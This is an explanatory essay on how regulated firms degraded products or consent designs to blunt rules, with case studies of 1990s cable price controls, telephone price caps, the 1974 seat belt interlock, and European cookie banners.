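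The Act also required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations that asked to be carried, which could have pushed out C-SPAN even without a price cap. But in Crawford's sample, the average number of broadcast stations on cable rose only from 5.5 to 5.8, too little to explain much of the reshuffling.

Operators could also take a popular channel out of the regulated package and sell it separately. A system in San Antonio removed TBS and WGN, priced them at $1 and 50 cents, and replaced them with VH-1, a comedy channel and part of the day's schedule from E!. A customer who bought back both old channels paid 17 cents a month less than before. Elsewhere, companies shifted charges between services just before the FCC froze prices. In Hollywood, the bare broadcast package went up from $2.10 to $9.85 while the next tier and the remote control became cheaper, so a customer who took all three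 paid $24.10 both before and after. The change hit households that bought only the cheapest service hardest.

The FCC soon found that bills had risen for nearly a third of subscribers. In February 1994 it tightened the rules and raised the required cut to 17 per cent. Nine months later it loosened them, a change that Crawford's survey attributes to political pressure from cable companies. Under the new rules a system could raise its monthly price by up to $1.50 over two years if it added up to six channels, whatever those channels cost. In 1995 and 1996 the FCC made separate agreements with large operators. Time Warner, for example, could charge $1 more each year for five years in return for a $4 billion upgrade of its network. Congress then ended price controls on all but the basic package from March 1999.

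### Did subscribers gain?

Hazlett (1997), in *Prices and Outputs under Cable TV Reregulation*, compared cable bills and subscriber numbers with their earlier trends. The controls did hold prices down, and by October 1994 bills were about 9 per cent below trend. But subscriber growth was much slower while prices were falling, and returned to its old trend only after the FCC relaxed the controls and prices began to rise. Lower prices for the same service should have attracted more subscribers, so Hazlett infers that quality fell enough to cancel the benefit.

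The weakness of this argument is that the periods it compares differed in more than their price rules. About 60 per cent of households that could get cable already had it by 1993, so growth was likely to slow anyway. Hazlett's own figures on programming are also ambiguous. Operators' spending per subscriber on basic channels rose by 34 per cent in 1990, 18 per cent in 1991, 9 per cent in 1992 and 10 per cent in 1993. Most of the slowdown came before the price cuts, though companies may have been holding back because they expected the law. Spending never fell, so at worst these figures suggest slower improvement.

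Crawford collected prices, channels and subscriber numbers for 344 cable systems in February 1992 and again in August 1995. He used differences between places in what people bought to estimate how much the average household would pay for individual channels, such as $5.50 for ESPN and $6.41 for HBO. This let him value the change when a package lost ESPN and gained another channel, which a simple count of channels would miss. He found that the changes after the Act left households no better or worse off, with a gain of at most 3 cents per subscriber a month, even though the rules had required price cuts of 10 to 17 per cent.

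Lower quality was not the main reason. In Crawford's sample the total price of the basic and expanded packages rose by 8.7 per cent after inflation, while systems added channels, most of them popular ones. The few systems that created a new expanded package look more like the theory:

| Systems that added expanded packages | 1992 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the basic package | $17.74 | $15.62 |
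| Cable channels in the basic package | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Top-five channels in the basic package | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Price of all basic and expanded packages | $17.74 | $23.21 |

More than nine in ten subscribers to the basic package also bought the new packages, so most households kept their channels and paid more. Crawford warns that none of the differences between these groups of systems is statistically significant. His sample also omits most large urban systems, and his prices exclude equipment charges, which the Act reduced, so he may understate the Act's benefits.

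Hazlett's falling bills and Crawford's rising prices can be reconciled by their dates. Hazlett's 9 per cent refers to October 1994, a month before the FCC loosened the rules, and Crawford's second set of prices comes from nine months after it did. Official price indices also show cable prices falling by 2.3 per cent a year from May 1993 to November 1994 and then rising by about 5 per cent a year, so any gain a household made in 1994 could have disappeared by the following summer.

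An earlier experiment in California points towards Hazlett's view. From 1979 a cable system there could opt out of local price controls by paying 50 cents per subscriber a year. About a quarter of systems did. Hazlett found that their prices rose by about 10 per cent more than those of the systems that stayed under the controls, yet they did not lose subscribers by comparison, which suggests that quality rose too. The systems that paid presumably had the most to gain, so the result may not apply to the rest. Three quarters of operators chose not to pay the fee, which suggests that the controls constrained them little.

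### Monopolists degrade quality without a cap

These comparisons treat the quality an unregulated firm supplies as the normal level. That was fair in the worked example, because every buyer valued an improvement equally and the uncapped monopolist had no reason to skimp. When buyers value quality differently, a monopolist may deliberately make its cheaper product worse so that people who would pay for the expensive one don't buy the cheaper one instead.

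Suppose, again with invented figures, that a cable company has one light viewer and one enthusiast. The light viewer would pay $20 for the small package. The enthusiast would pay $30 for it and $40 for the full one. If the small package costs $20, the enthusiast would be $10 ahead by choosing it, so the company can charge no more than $30 for the full package, for a total of $50. If the company removes a sports channel from the small package, the light viewer will still pay $17 for it, but the enthusiast values it at only $21. The company can then charge $17 for the small package and $36 for the full one, for a total of $53, even though the small package is worse and the full one is unchanged.

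Crawford and Shum (2007), in *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television*, estimated how much cable companies degraded their cheaper packages in 1995. They assumed that each company had chosen its packages to maximise profit, and inferred the quality of those packages from prices and market shares. In markets with three packages, the two cheaper ones were at least 11 and 30 per cent worse than competing firms would have offered. In markets with two, the cheaper one was at least 45 per cent worse.

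They then compared places where the local authority was certified to regulate cable prices with places where it was not. Cable systems under certified authorities offered 25 per cent more services, and their low- and medium-quality packages were 24 per cent better. Prices were higher, but customers got more quality for each dollar. The simple model of a price cap predicts the opposite.

The cheaper packages probably improved because the 1992 Act also set what amounted to a minimum standard. It required each system to offer a basic package containing all the broadcast stations it carried, along with public and educational channels. In theory, capping the price of the expensive package also leaves the company with less to gain from steering enthusiasts towards it, and therefore less reason to make the cheap one worse. But the cap should also have made the best packages worse, and Crawford and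 Shum found those slightly better. Their result depends on inferred quality, and because local authorities chose whether to seek certification, the towns that did so may already have had keener viewers or better systems.

### Telephone price caps

Telephone regulation shows the effect of price caps more clearly in one respect, because many states switched to them from another form of price control. Under the earlier rate-of-return regulation, a company could charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its investment. It had little reason to spend less on repairs, and it may have supplied more quality than customers wanted to pay for. Under a price cap, the company keeps whatever it saves. According to Abel (2000), *The Performance of the State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, four states had telephone price caps in 1990 and 37 had them in 1999. Starting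 in 1991, the FCC also capped what local telephone companies could charge long-distance companies for access to their networks.

*Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) examines telephone service between 1991 and 2002. It looks at price regulation and at "earnings sharing", in which a company must share some of its profits with customers. Under these plans, companies installed new lines faster, customers reported fewer faults, and satisfaction was higher. But companies kept fewer installation appointments and took longer to fix reported faults.

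Abel describes earlier research by Ai and Sappington, covering 1992 to 1996, which also found longer repair times under price caps, but fewer complaints. One plausible explanation is that companies bought modern equipment, which fails less often, and employed fewer people to repair it. Price caps were associated with more digital switching and fibre-optic cable, though some companies had promised that investment in return for the new rules.

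The record for interstate access, the service that local companies sell to long-distance carriers, looks worse. Its overall quality fell between 1991 and 2000, judging by installation times, appointments met, trouble reports and repair times. This doesn't contradict the mixed record for households and businesses, because the buyers and the regulator were different. A long-distance company that needed a connection to local customers often had no other supplier. The cause of the decline is also harder to identify. For household and business service, states adopted new rules at different times, so researchers could compare states that had them with states that did not. A technical appendix by Ai and colleagues describes statistical controls for the possibility that service quality influenced a state's choice of rules. The federal cap on access charges applied from the start of the 1991 to 2000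 period, so the decline could have come from the cap or from other changes in the industry, such as the rapid growth of data traffic.

A combined verdict on quality also hides trade-offs that customers may judge differently. A slow repair may outweigh years with fewer faults for a business whose only line is dead, but perhaps not for most households. A decline in quality does not necessarily mean that customers lost overall. Abel points out that they may be better off with somewhat worse service if it is cheaper, or if the older rules had produced quality that cost more than it was worth.

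### Standards and penalties

Unlike the regulators of cable channels, telephone regulators could measure quality and order companies to meet a standard. Many commissions set benchmarks for things like repair times and attached penalties to their price caps. In 2002, Weisman saw little or no evidence that price caps had made service worse, but he compared three ways to enforce a benchmark and found that a badly designed penalty can reduce quality.

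If a company forfeits a share of its revenue for missing the benchmark, it has a reason to improve service, but it also expects to keep less of the revenue that better service brings in, while still paying the whole cost. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, an even chance of missing the benchmark and a penalty of 10 per cent of revenue if it does. Spending $1 million on repairs that bring in $1.03 million would be worthwhile without the penalty. With the penalty, the company expects to keep only 95 per cent of the extra revenue, or about $980,000, which is less than the repairs cost. The repairs become worthwhile again if they also lower the chance of missing the benchmark by one percentage point, since that saves about another $100,000 in expected penalties. The penalty therefore works best on a company that is close to the benchmark, and may discourage one that is sure to miss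 it from improving service.

Idaho and Oregon tried a related scheme in which telephone companies shared revenue with customers, but both abandoned it because of service quality problems. Some regulators prefer to lower the price cap when a company misses its targets. Weisman finds that this approach has much the same weakness.

A penalty based on profit avoids this problem. Profit is what remains after costs, so the penalty reduces the company's share of the cost of better service as well as its share of the revenue. Weisman shows that a larger profit penalty always encourages investment in quality. But the company also keeps less of what it saves by running efficiently, and rewarding efficiency was the main reason for having a price cap. Neither kind of penalty can deter more once it reaches any legal maximum.

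Weisman prefers publishing whether the company met the benchmark, on a website or in customers' bills. This needs no fine and leaves the reward for efficiency intact, but it works only if customers can respond. People with one local telephone company can't easily leave it, though they can take their mobile or internet business elsewhere. Weisman finds that a company therefore invests more in its regulated service when it also sells related services in competitive markets. American regulators had some control over whether companies sold such services, because the regional telephone companies needed permission to enter the long-distance market.

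The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave regulators another reason to monitor service quality. It opened local telephone service to new competitors, many of which had to rely on the established companies' networks. An established company could hurt these rivals by giving them slow or faulty connections, so it might profit from poor service even without a price cap. Commissions responded with plans that measured the established companies' performance and penalised failures. Wood and Sappington (2004), in *On the design of performance measurement plans*, used simulations to illustrate how large such penalties can be.

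### From incentive to motive

All of these studies measure what companies did, and most explain it by the profit the companies stood to make, which suggests that they degraded their products to cut costs. Cable subscriptions recovered after the FCC loosened its rules, which is consistent with that explanation but also with a political motive.

Moving channels out of the regulated package is strategic degradation if the operator does it to escape the cap, and the timing suggests that many did. Hazlett reports that the number of households on expanded packages rose from 3.8 million in 1989 to 12.2 million in 1990, when Congress was considering bills that would have regulated only the lowest tier. Operators had used the same method under local price controls and had largely given it up after 1984. Operators may have had other reasons, since separate packages can also help a monopolist charge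 enthusiasts more, but those reasons are unlikely to have come and gone with the threat of regulation.

The best evidence of what a cable company was thinking is a memo about fees that someone leaked to the Washington Post in November 1993. A vice-president of Tele-Communications, Inc., the largest operator, had sent it to more than 500 local managers. In it he explained how they could charge more for service calls, video-recorder connections and changes of package, which he described as unregulated. He wrote that customers would get used to it, and that the best news was that "we can blame it on reregulation and the government now".

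The memo shows that an executive of a company with nearly 20 per cent of American cable subscribers planned to blame the government so that customers would not blame the company, and expected them to accept the excuse. It does not mention making programmes worse or getting the law repealed. The fees would have raised money whether or not the law was repealed, so the company did not need the political gain in the payoff condition set out earlier.

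Before Congress passed the Act, cable companies campaigned against it with national advertisements claiming that regulation would raise customers' bills. For many customers it did, partly because of choices the companies then made. This looks suspicious, but the forecast could have been sincere, since anyone who knew the business could see how easy the cap would be to avoid. Owners of cable channels also opposed the law, apparently because they expected operators to drop their channels or move them to packages with fewer viewers. Broadcasters, who competed with cable for viewers, campaigned for it. Hazlett takes this as a sign that both groups expected cable to become worse value. The Act also gave broadcasters new rights against cable companies, which was another reason to support it, although they had argued for price controls in 1990, when those rights were not at issue.

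The FCC first responded to the higher bills by demanding larger cuts, a setback for the companies if they had hoped the bills would turn regulators against the cap. The later retreat followed pressure from the companies, and nothing in Crawford's history of it suggests that angry subscribers had asked for an end to the controls.

Telephone companies had even less reason to discredit price caps through bad service, because they wanted the caps. According to Abel, many had lobbied for the change from rate-of-return regulation, and by 2000 more than a dozen states had plans that were about to expire or were under review. A company that hoped for renewal had to keep complaints down. It could still save money on repairs, and consumer groups accused some companies of doing so. In a California dispute recorded by the state's utilities commission (CPUC), the consumer group TURN used repair and installation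 records to argue that incentives to cut costs and raise revenue had lowered service quality.

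## The American seat belt interlock of 1974

The seat belt interlock kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Nearly every 1974 model sold in the United States had one. It angered so many people that Congress banned the requirement in October 1974. The same law made it harder to require airbags, a requirement the Ford Motor Company had been fighting since 1970. Critics later accused Ford of planning the whole sequence of events.

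### From airbags to interlocks

Seat belts were among the first things the federal government required after a 1966 law let it set safety standards for cars, but few people wore them. Observers watched more than 4,000 drivers of recent models and found that 16 per cent wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 per cent in small cities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore wanted "passive restraints", which protect people without requiring them to do anything. In practice, this meant airbags. Its rule of March 1971 would have required passive restraints in the front seats of all new cars from August 1973.

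*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) traces the rule in detail. Albaum spent 18 years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags and supported his study, so he had little reason to be lenient toward the carmakers.

On 27 April 1971, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, met Richard Nixon in the Oval Office, days before the company planned to challenge the rule in court. Nixon secretly taped the meeting, and the website for the Frontline television documentary *Rollover* has the transcript. Henry Ford said that new requirements could add as much as $700 or $800 to the price of a car within four years. Iacocca complained that nobody in government would discuss costs with him, that it was too late to redesign the next models, and that Japanese firms with much lower wages would take the market. He called shoulder harnesses and headrests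 "complete wastes of money". Nixon promised to look into the airbag rule. Nobody mentioned an interlock in the parts of the tape that the archivists could make out.

Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) reproduces White House papers from the following months. Three days after the meeting, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman told Transportation Secretary John Volpe that the president wanted the order suspended. Volpe predicted an "avalanche" of newspaper protest but agreed to comply.

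Volpe's department then negotiated with the carmakers. In a memo of 31 August, which Albaum quotes, Volpe wrote that Ford and Chrysler hoped to keep using belts that people had to fasten themselves. The companies expected to prove that such belts, with interlocks, would save as many lives as passive restraints. If they succeeded, they expected the airbag requirement to disappear. Volpe's department did not believe that belts would solve the problem, but Volpe was willing to accept a delay.

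NHTSA published the compromise on 1 October 1971. It postponed passive restraints until August 1975 and let carmakers fit belts with interlocks from August 1973 until then. According to Albaum, the agency cited no research on whether interlocks worked, because none existed. The heads of Ford, Chrysler and General Motors told another Nixon aide, Peter Flanigan, that they found the new timetable "entirely acceptable". Flanigan told Nixon that they would publicly say they would have preferred a later date.

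Carmakers could still choose airbags. General Motors offered them on some of its larger 1974 cars, but few customers bought them, and the interlock became the usual way to comply.

### How the interlock worked

Since January 1972, most new cars had carried a buzzer and a light that came on for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear without a belt. Drivers soon learned to buckle the belt behind them and leave it there, or to tie a knot in it so that it could not retract. The interlock defeated both tricks by checking the order of events, as the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review for the National Academies, explains:

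1. A sensor in the seat detected the weight of an occupant.
2. A second sensor detected whether the occupant had then fastened the belt, or at least pulled it out by more than four inches.
3. A logic circuit let the engine start only if the second event followed the first. A belt that was already buckled when the driver sat down did not count.
4. If someone unfastened a belt during the journey, a buzzer sounded, but the engine kept running.

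The seat sensor could not tell a person from a bag of groceries or a dog, so either could keep the car from starting. A former Ford employee recalled these faults in The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry website. He believed in the device but cursed his own, and his wife thought Ford was insane. He had to lean out of the door to reverse down his long, curving driveway, so he had to fasten the belt to start the engine, unfasten it to lean out, and fasten it again at the road.

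Another reader of the same article had worse trouble with a 1974 Mercury, which would not start however many times he buckled the belt. The dealer could not find the fault at a reasonable price, so the owner had the dealer install a separate starter button on the dashboard. A different reader remembered that a Plymouth had a switch under the bonnet that allowed a single start if the system failed.

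Many owners disabled the interlock, often with a mechanic's help. In a comment on The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011), one reader wrote that his father bought a new Ford estate car, drove it home, reached under the seat and unplugged the connector.

### Belt use before and after

NHTSA had paid for one test in rental cars before the rule took effect. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no reminder, on about half of trips in cars with buzzers, and on 56 per cent in cars with interlocks. The difference between buzzers and interlocks was not statistically significant. But people are less likely to tamper with a rented car than with their own, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if they owned the car. A study of privately owned cars had already found that the buzzer made almost no difference.

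Once the 1974 models were on the road, a researcher named Leon Robertson compared belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities. The Transportation Research Board gives his results:

| Share of drivers wearing | 1972 cars, no reminder | 1972 cars, buzzer | 1973 cars, buzzer | 1974 cars, interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap and shoulder belts | not given | not given | 7% | 48% |
| Lap belt only | not given | not given | 21% | 11% |
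| Any belt | 23% | 25% | 28% | 59% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the interlock rule also brought in a combined lap and shoulder belt, which could have raised shoulder-belt use by itself. Belt use still more than doubled on that comparison. However, 41 per cent of drivers in cars that were not supposed to start without a fastened belt were not wearing one.

Westefeld and Phillips surveyed drivers in 19 cities for NHTSA and found a larger rise in belt use, from 28 to 67 per cent. The increase shrank as more owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA at the time, later said he felt the device had saved lives.

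### The backlash

Before the new models arrived, Bobit warned fleet managers in *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page* that they were about to give up personal freedom and pay to do so. Once the complaints began, Bobit (1973) predicted in *Nader Stinks. Screw Nader* that most of the fleet industry would soon agree with his headline. Bobit praised Ford for having promoted seat belts years earlier and blamed consumer advocates for making them compulsory. But Ralph Nader, the country's best-known car safety campaigner, had attacked the compromise that produced the interlock as soon as NHTSA announced it.

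By 19 October 1973, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, and it estimated that over 98 per cent were hostile. The writers called it cumbersome and an infringement of their rights. That was a small number of letters for a country that bought 11.4 million cars that year, and people who like a safety device seldom write in. In a survey by the insurers' institute, at least 29 per cent of drivers of 1974 cars named the interlock among the features they liked least, but the majority did not. Still, by August 1974, according to Time magazine, the volume and vehemence of constituents' mail had impressed members of the House.

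On 12 August 1974, Louis Wyman, a Republican from New Hampshire, proposed an amendment to a vehicle safety bill. It would have banned the interlock requirement and every required belt warning except a light. It would also have made NHTSA let carmakers choose belts instead of airbags from the 1977 models onwards. Members told stories of stranded motorists and talked about freedom of choice. John Moss, the amendment's main opponent, told them that the interlock resulted from Nixon's intervention after he met Henry Ford. Moss made little effort to save the interlock and concentrated on the airbag clause. The House passed the amendment by 339 votes to 49, and Time found that few members seemed to realise what it would do to airbags. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet, however, told its readers that drivers with a free choice would hardly pay $200 for an airbag, so making airbags optional would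 put an end to them.

The Senate backed a similar proposal by 64 to 21 in September. Consumer groups and insurers lobbied to save the airbag, and the two houses settled on a compromise, which President Gerald Ford, no relation to the carmaking family, signed in late October. In a statement now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1974), he called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual" and urged everyone to buckle up anyway. The law had three main effects on seat belts and airbags:

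- NHTSA could no longer require interlocks.
- It could not require a belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.
- Before it required any restraint other than belts, it had to hold public hearings and send the rule to Congress, which then had 60 days to reject it.

Later that year Congress also scrapped a programme of grants for states that made drivers wear their belts.

A light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced the interlock. In a test on rental cars at the Phoenix airport, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the new warning wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of drivers with no warning. The warning was still the federal standard in 2004, and the Transportation Research Board could find no scientific basis for its length.

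The dispute over interlocks further delayed airbags. NHTSA had proposed a new passive-restraint rule in March 1974 but cited the dispute as a reason to put off a decision. Albaum writes that the reaction to interlocks hindered airbag regulation for another ten years. In 1984 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, starting with the 1987 models, and a 1991 law specifically required airbags.

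The original ban on interlocks lasted almost four decades, until a 2012 transport law let NHTSA accept them as one way to meet a standard, though it still could not require them. The law also removed the eight-second limit on buzzers. BMW soon asked to use an interlock to satisfy some safety requirements. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, NHTSA refused in 2013 because it wanted more research on whether interlocks made people wear belts. General Motors then voluntarily offered an interlock on some 2015 fleet cars. It let the engine start but stopped the driver from shifting into gear for 30 seconds.

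### Did Ford plan it?

In 1977 Mother Jones, a left-wing American magazine, described a plot in which Ford promoted the interlock to get rid of the airbag, then got Congress to end the interlock requirement. Unnamed congressional staff said that Ford had written the Wyman amendment. The magazine called this one of the "most brilliantly executed double fixes" in the history of lobbying.

The accusation combines three claims: that Ford preferred the interlock to airbags, that it expected drivers to rebel, and that it wanted them to.

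Ford clearly preferred the interlock to airbags. In June 1971 it ran newspaper advertisements that questioned airbags and mentioned, as a cheaper possibility, a car that would not start unless people buckled up. It raised the idea with NHTSA repeatedly that year, and Volpe's memo records what it hoped to gain. Peugeot, Renault and two groups from the seat belt business had already suggested interlocks to NHTSA in 1970. Albaum thinks the interlock option most likely emerged from the negotiations that Nixon started, though he finds no direct evidence that the White House suggested it.

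By the spring of 1973, Ford was apprehensive about how the press and public would react to the interlock. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat petitioned NHTSA to drop it because they feared that unreliable systems would annoy their customers, but Ford did not join them. There is little evidence of what reaction Ford expected in 1971, when it was promoting the device. On the White House tape, Nixon, apparently talking about seat belt warning lights, says that he would never have one on his car. Henry Ford replies that a dealer may not remove it but an independent garage can. He evidently knew that some motorists would want such devices removed, but that falls well short of predicting a revolt in Congress.

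The record counts against the claim that Ford wanted the revolt. The plan in Volpe's memo depended on the interlock working. If drivers rejected it, belt use would stay low and NHTSA would have a better case for airbags. In June 1974, two months before the House voted, all four big American carmakers told the agency that a passive-restraint rule was unnecessary because interlocks had tripled belt use, which would keep rising. If Ford had hoped the interlock would fail, it would have had no reason to centre its argument on the device's success.

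Ford's engineers also worked to make the device less irritating. Rukavina and Wilke (1974), in *Ford Ignition Interlock Design Considerations*, describe a restart mode, protection against voltage spikes, and a filter for seat bounce, presumably so that a bump in the road would not register as a passenger getting out. The paper does not show how many cars had these features, but Ford probably would not have paid for them if it had wanted to anger its customers.

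Mother Jones is also unreliable on the details. It puts Chrysler's president, Lynn Townsend, at a meeting with Henry Ford and Nixon, but the tape of 27 April has only the two Ford executives, Nixon and Ehrlichman. It describes airbags as no longer under consideration once the interlock rule took effect, but NHTSA was still planning to require passive restraints at that point. Albaum traces the Wyman amendment from the House floor to the final law and does not attribute it to Ford. Even if the staff members were right, their account would show that Ford exploited the backlash in 1974, not that it had planned one three years earlier.

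The Transportation Research Board instead blames the interlock's failure on the hurried introduction, without proper field trials, of an intrusive device that the public was not ready for. The former Ford employee agrees and says that carmakers had only six months to prepare, but NHTSA adopted the rule in February 1972, 18 months before it took effect. The agency was still changing details in June 1973. Ford had pushed for the device, and NHTSA had accepted it, without much evidence that drivers would tolerate it.

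Ford's conduct also differs from strategic degradation because the interlock option itself required a car that would not start until the front-seat belts were fastened. Much of the annoyance therefore came from the rule rather than from how Ford chose to comply, although Ford had earlier helped to get that option into the rule. Ford also had less reason to fear losing customers over the interlock once every rival had to fit one or sell airbags, and the public's tendency to blame Washington lowered the risk further.

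After the House vote, the carmakers had a better option than the interlock, because Wyman's amendment would have protected them from an airbag requirement whether or not anyone wore a belt. By early September, Iacocca was calling for an end to the interlock, which he later claimed he and Ford's engineers had developed.

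## Cookie consent banners in Europe

European law requires websites to get consent for certain uses of a visitor's phone or computer. It does not prescribe the cookie banner, whereas the interlock rule itself required a car that would not start. Websites design the consent request themselves, and many made agreeing much easier than refusing.

A cookie is a small text file that a site stores in a visitor's browser and can read later. An online shop uses one to remember what is in the basket. An advertising company can use one to recognise the same person on many sites.

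### What the law requires

Since a 2009 amendment, Article 5(3) of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive has required sites to explain why they want to store information on a visitor's device, or read information already there, and to get the visitor's consent first. The article exempts anything strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for, such as a login or a shopping basket. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the visitor must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

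A site that sets only strictly necessary cookies needs no banner. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*, an Austrian news report, attributes this view to the country's data protection authority. The report adds that a site can carry advertising without tracking, because advertisements can match the content of a page rather than a profile of the reader.

### What the banners looked like

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,000 notices from popular European websites in August 2018. About 86 per cent gave visitors either no options or only a button to confirm. Only 3 per cent showed "accept" and "decline" buttons straight away, and 57 per cent steered visitors towards agreeing, for example with a brightly coloured "accept" button or pre-ticked boxes.

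Researchers call such designs dark patterns. *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) looked for them in 300 consent notices on news sites. It found dark patterns in 297, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the GDPR.

Many sites get their banner from a consent management platform, a company that supplies the pop-up and records the visitor's answer. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated scan, run in September 2019, of the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom, which was then still in the EU. The scan captured banners from the five most common platforms on 680 sites.

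| Design | Share of the 680 sites |
|---|---|
| No "reject all" button anywhere | 50.1% |
| "Reject all" as easy to reach as "accept all" | 12.6% |
| Optional purposes or companies ticked in advance | 56.2% |
| Consent assumed from scrolling, browsing or merely visiting | 32.5% |
| Met all three minimum conditions | 11.8% |

The three conditions were that consent required a deliberate act, refusing took no more clicks than accepting, and nothing optional was already ticked. Four of the five platforms had at least some clients whose banners met these conditions, so the software generally allowed sites to comply with them. On sites that listed the companies involved, the median number was 315, and visitors would need about half an hour to read the descriptions of what they were agreeing to.

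### What the designs did to people's answers

Nouwens and colleagues then recruited 40 people in the United States, most of them students, who installed a browser extension. The extension inserted a consent notice into every fourth page they visited and rotated through eight designs. When the first page of the notice had no "reject all" button, the probability of consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. When the first page listed purposes or companies in detail, the probability fell by 8 to 20 points. In 93 per cent of cases people never went beyond the first page, so few would have found a refusal button on the second. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but each person saw every design, so differences between people do not explain the result.

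Utz and colleagues ran a much larger test on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site who had come to read about products. In one experiment, some visitors saw a list of cookie categories with empty boxes, and others saw the same list with the boxes already ticked. The researchers compared the answers with records from Cookiebot, a consent platform, covering about 3 million decisions on 2,000 sites.

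| Share who accepted everything, among visitors who decided | Boxes empty | Boxes ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Sites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The table excludes most visitors to the shopping site, because they ignored the notice. When they are included, pre-ticked boxes led about 30 per cent of mobile visitors and 10 per cent of desktop visitors to accept everything, against fewer than 0.1 per cent with empty boxes. More people accepted than declined when the site offered plain "accept" and "decline" buttons of equal prominence, so the low figure for empty boxes does not mean that hardly anyone will accept cookies.

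In another of the experiments, 37 per cent of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom left corner, where it tended to cover the text, but only 3 per cent responded to a thin bar at the top. Under the GDPR, ignoring a notice is not consent, so a site that wants to track people has a reason to put the notice where it gets in the way. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them, and 16 thought the site would not work otherwise. Very few visitors took the survey, and those who did may have had stronger feelings than the rest.

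### Which designs broke the law

Many of these banners broke even the letter of the law. The GDPR's preamble explicitly rules out pre-ticked boxes, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that they had not been valid consent under the previous law either. Sites that treated scrolling as consent also broke the rule, because scrolling is not the clear affirmative action that the GDPR requires.

A missing refusal button is a harder case, since the GDPR does not specify how many buttons a banner needs. The French data protection authority, CNIL, settled the question for France on 31 December 2021, when it sanctioned Google and Meta because their banners put "accept" on the first screen and refusal further in. *Cookiescanner* (2023) puts Google's fine at €150 million. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google then changed its banner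 across the EU, and that CNIL has imposed €645 million in fines over cookies, more than any other authority. The Italian authority, however, has advised that a visitor's first action on a site should only ever be to give consent, so a banner that was illegal in France could be close to official advice in Italy.

Repeated prompts are a better example of letter compliance. Neither law sets how long a site must respect a refusal, so a site can remember a "yes" for months but keep asking anyone who said "no". The long lists of companies also have a basis in the law, which requires consent to be specific and informed.

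Compliance has improved since then, from a very low level. Dimova and colleagues used web archives to replay the banners of 2,479 European sites that had shown one throughout 2018–2024. The share offering both acceptance and refusal rose from 2.9 to 30.7 per cent. The method missed many banners and counted refusal options even when they were buried in a menu. *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites a 2025 study in which fewer than 15 per cent of the 10,000 leading European sites had fully compliant banners. This figure is lower, probably because the test was stricter.

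Fines seem to have increased compliance in France. Dimova and colleagues found that 16 per cent more French sites had complied by March 2022, and another 22 per cent by that September, but they saw no similar increase after the French regulator, CNIL, published its recommendations in 2020. Across countries, though, compliance was more closely correlated with published guidance than with the number of enforcement cases. These correlations cannot show cause, and one of the researchers works at CNIL, which has an interest in the finding that regulators matter.

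### Why sites made refusal hard

Sites made refusal hard because they earn more when visitors consent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a news site has 10 million visits a month and earns €5 per thousand visits from ads that track the reader and €2 from ads that do not. If half its visitors consent, it earns €35,000 a month. If it removes the refusal button from the first screen and consent rises by 22 points, as in the American experiment, it earns €41,600. The change would lose money only if it drove away more than about one visit in six.

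Bruegel also attributes the designs to profit. Profit is enough to explain them without any plan to discredit the law. Sites earn the money immediately, whether or not the law changes, and a single site could hardly hope to bring down an EU law by annoying its own readers. Even where the design was legal, it counts as strategic degradation and not just a response to cost, because its purpose was to escape a rule meant to let people refuse. But the backlash looks like a by-product. None of the research on banners cites an internal document showing that a publisher or advertising company hoped pop-ups would turn people against the GDPR.

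The advertising industry also resisted proposals for fewer banners. More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced Do Not Track, a setting that told every site that the user refused tracking. According to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, an article by the German news site Netzpolitik, advertisers ignored it. In the late 2010s the European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding but failed against strong resistance from the industry. Advertising companies could have accepted either signal if they had mainly wanted to be rid of banners, but they kept the banners, which brought in more consent despite annoying people.

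### From annoyance to a reform proposal

By 2019 Utz and colleagues were describing website visitors as fatigued. Some people installed browser extensions that removed the banners, which often meant that sites tracked them without asking. Much of the blame went to lawmakers. Maruccia (2025) made the accusation in the headline of a report on the reform, *Europe wants to kill the cookie pop-ups they created*. Although he supports strong privacy rights, Kollnig (2026) wrote in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* that the banners remind Europeans daily that something is wrong with the EU's approach to digital regulation. These two commentators' views do not show how the public as a whole divides the blame between websites and the law.

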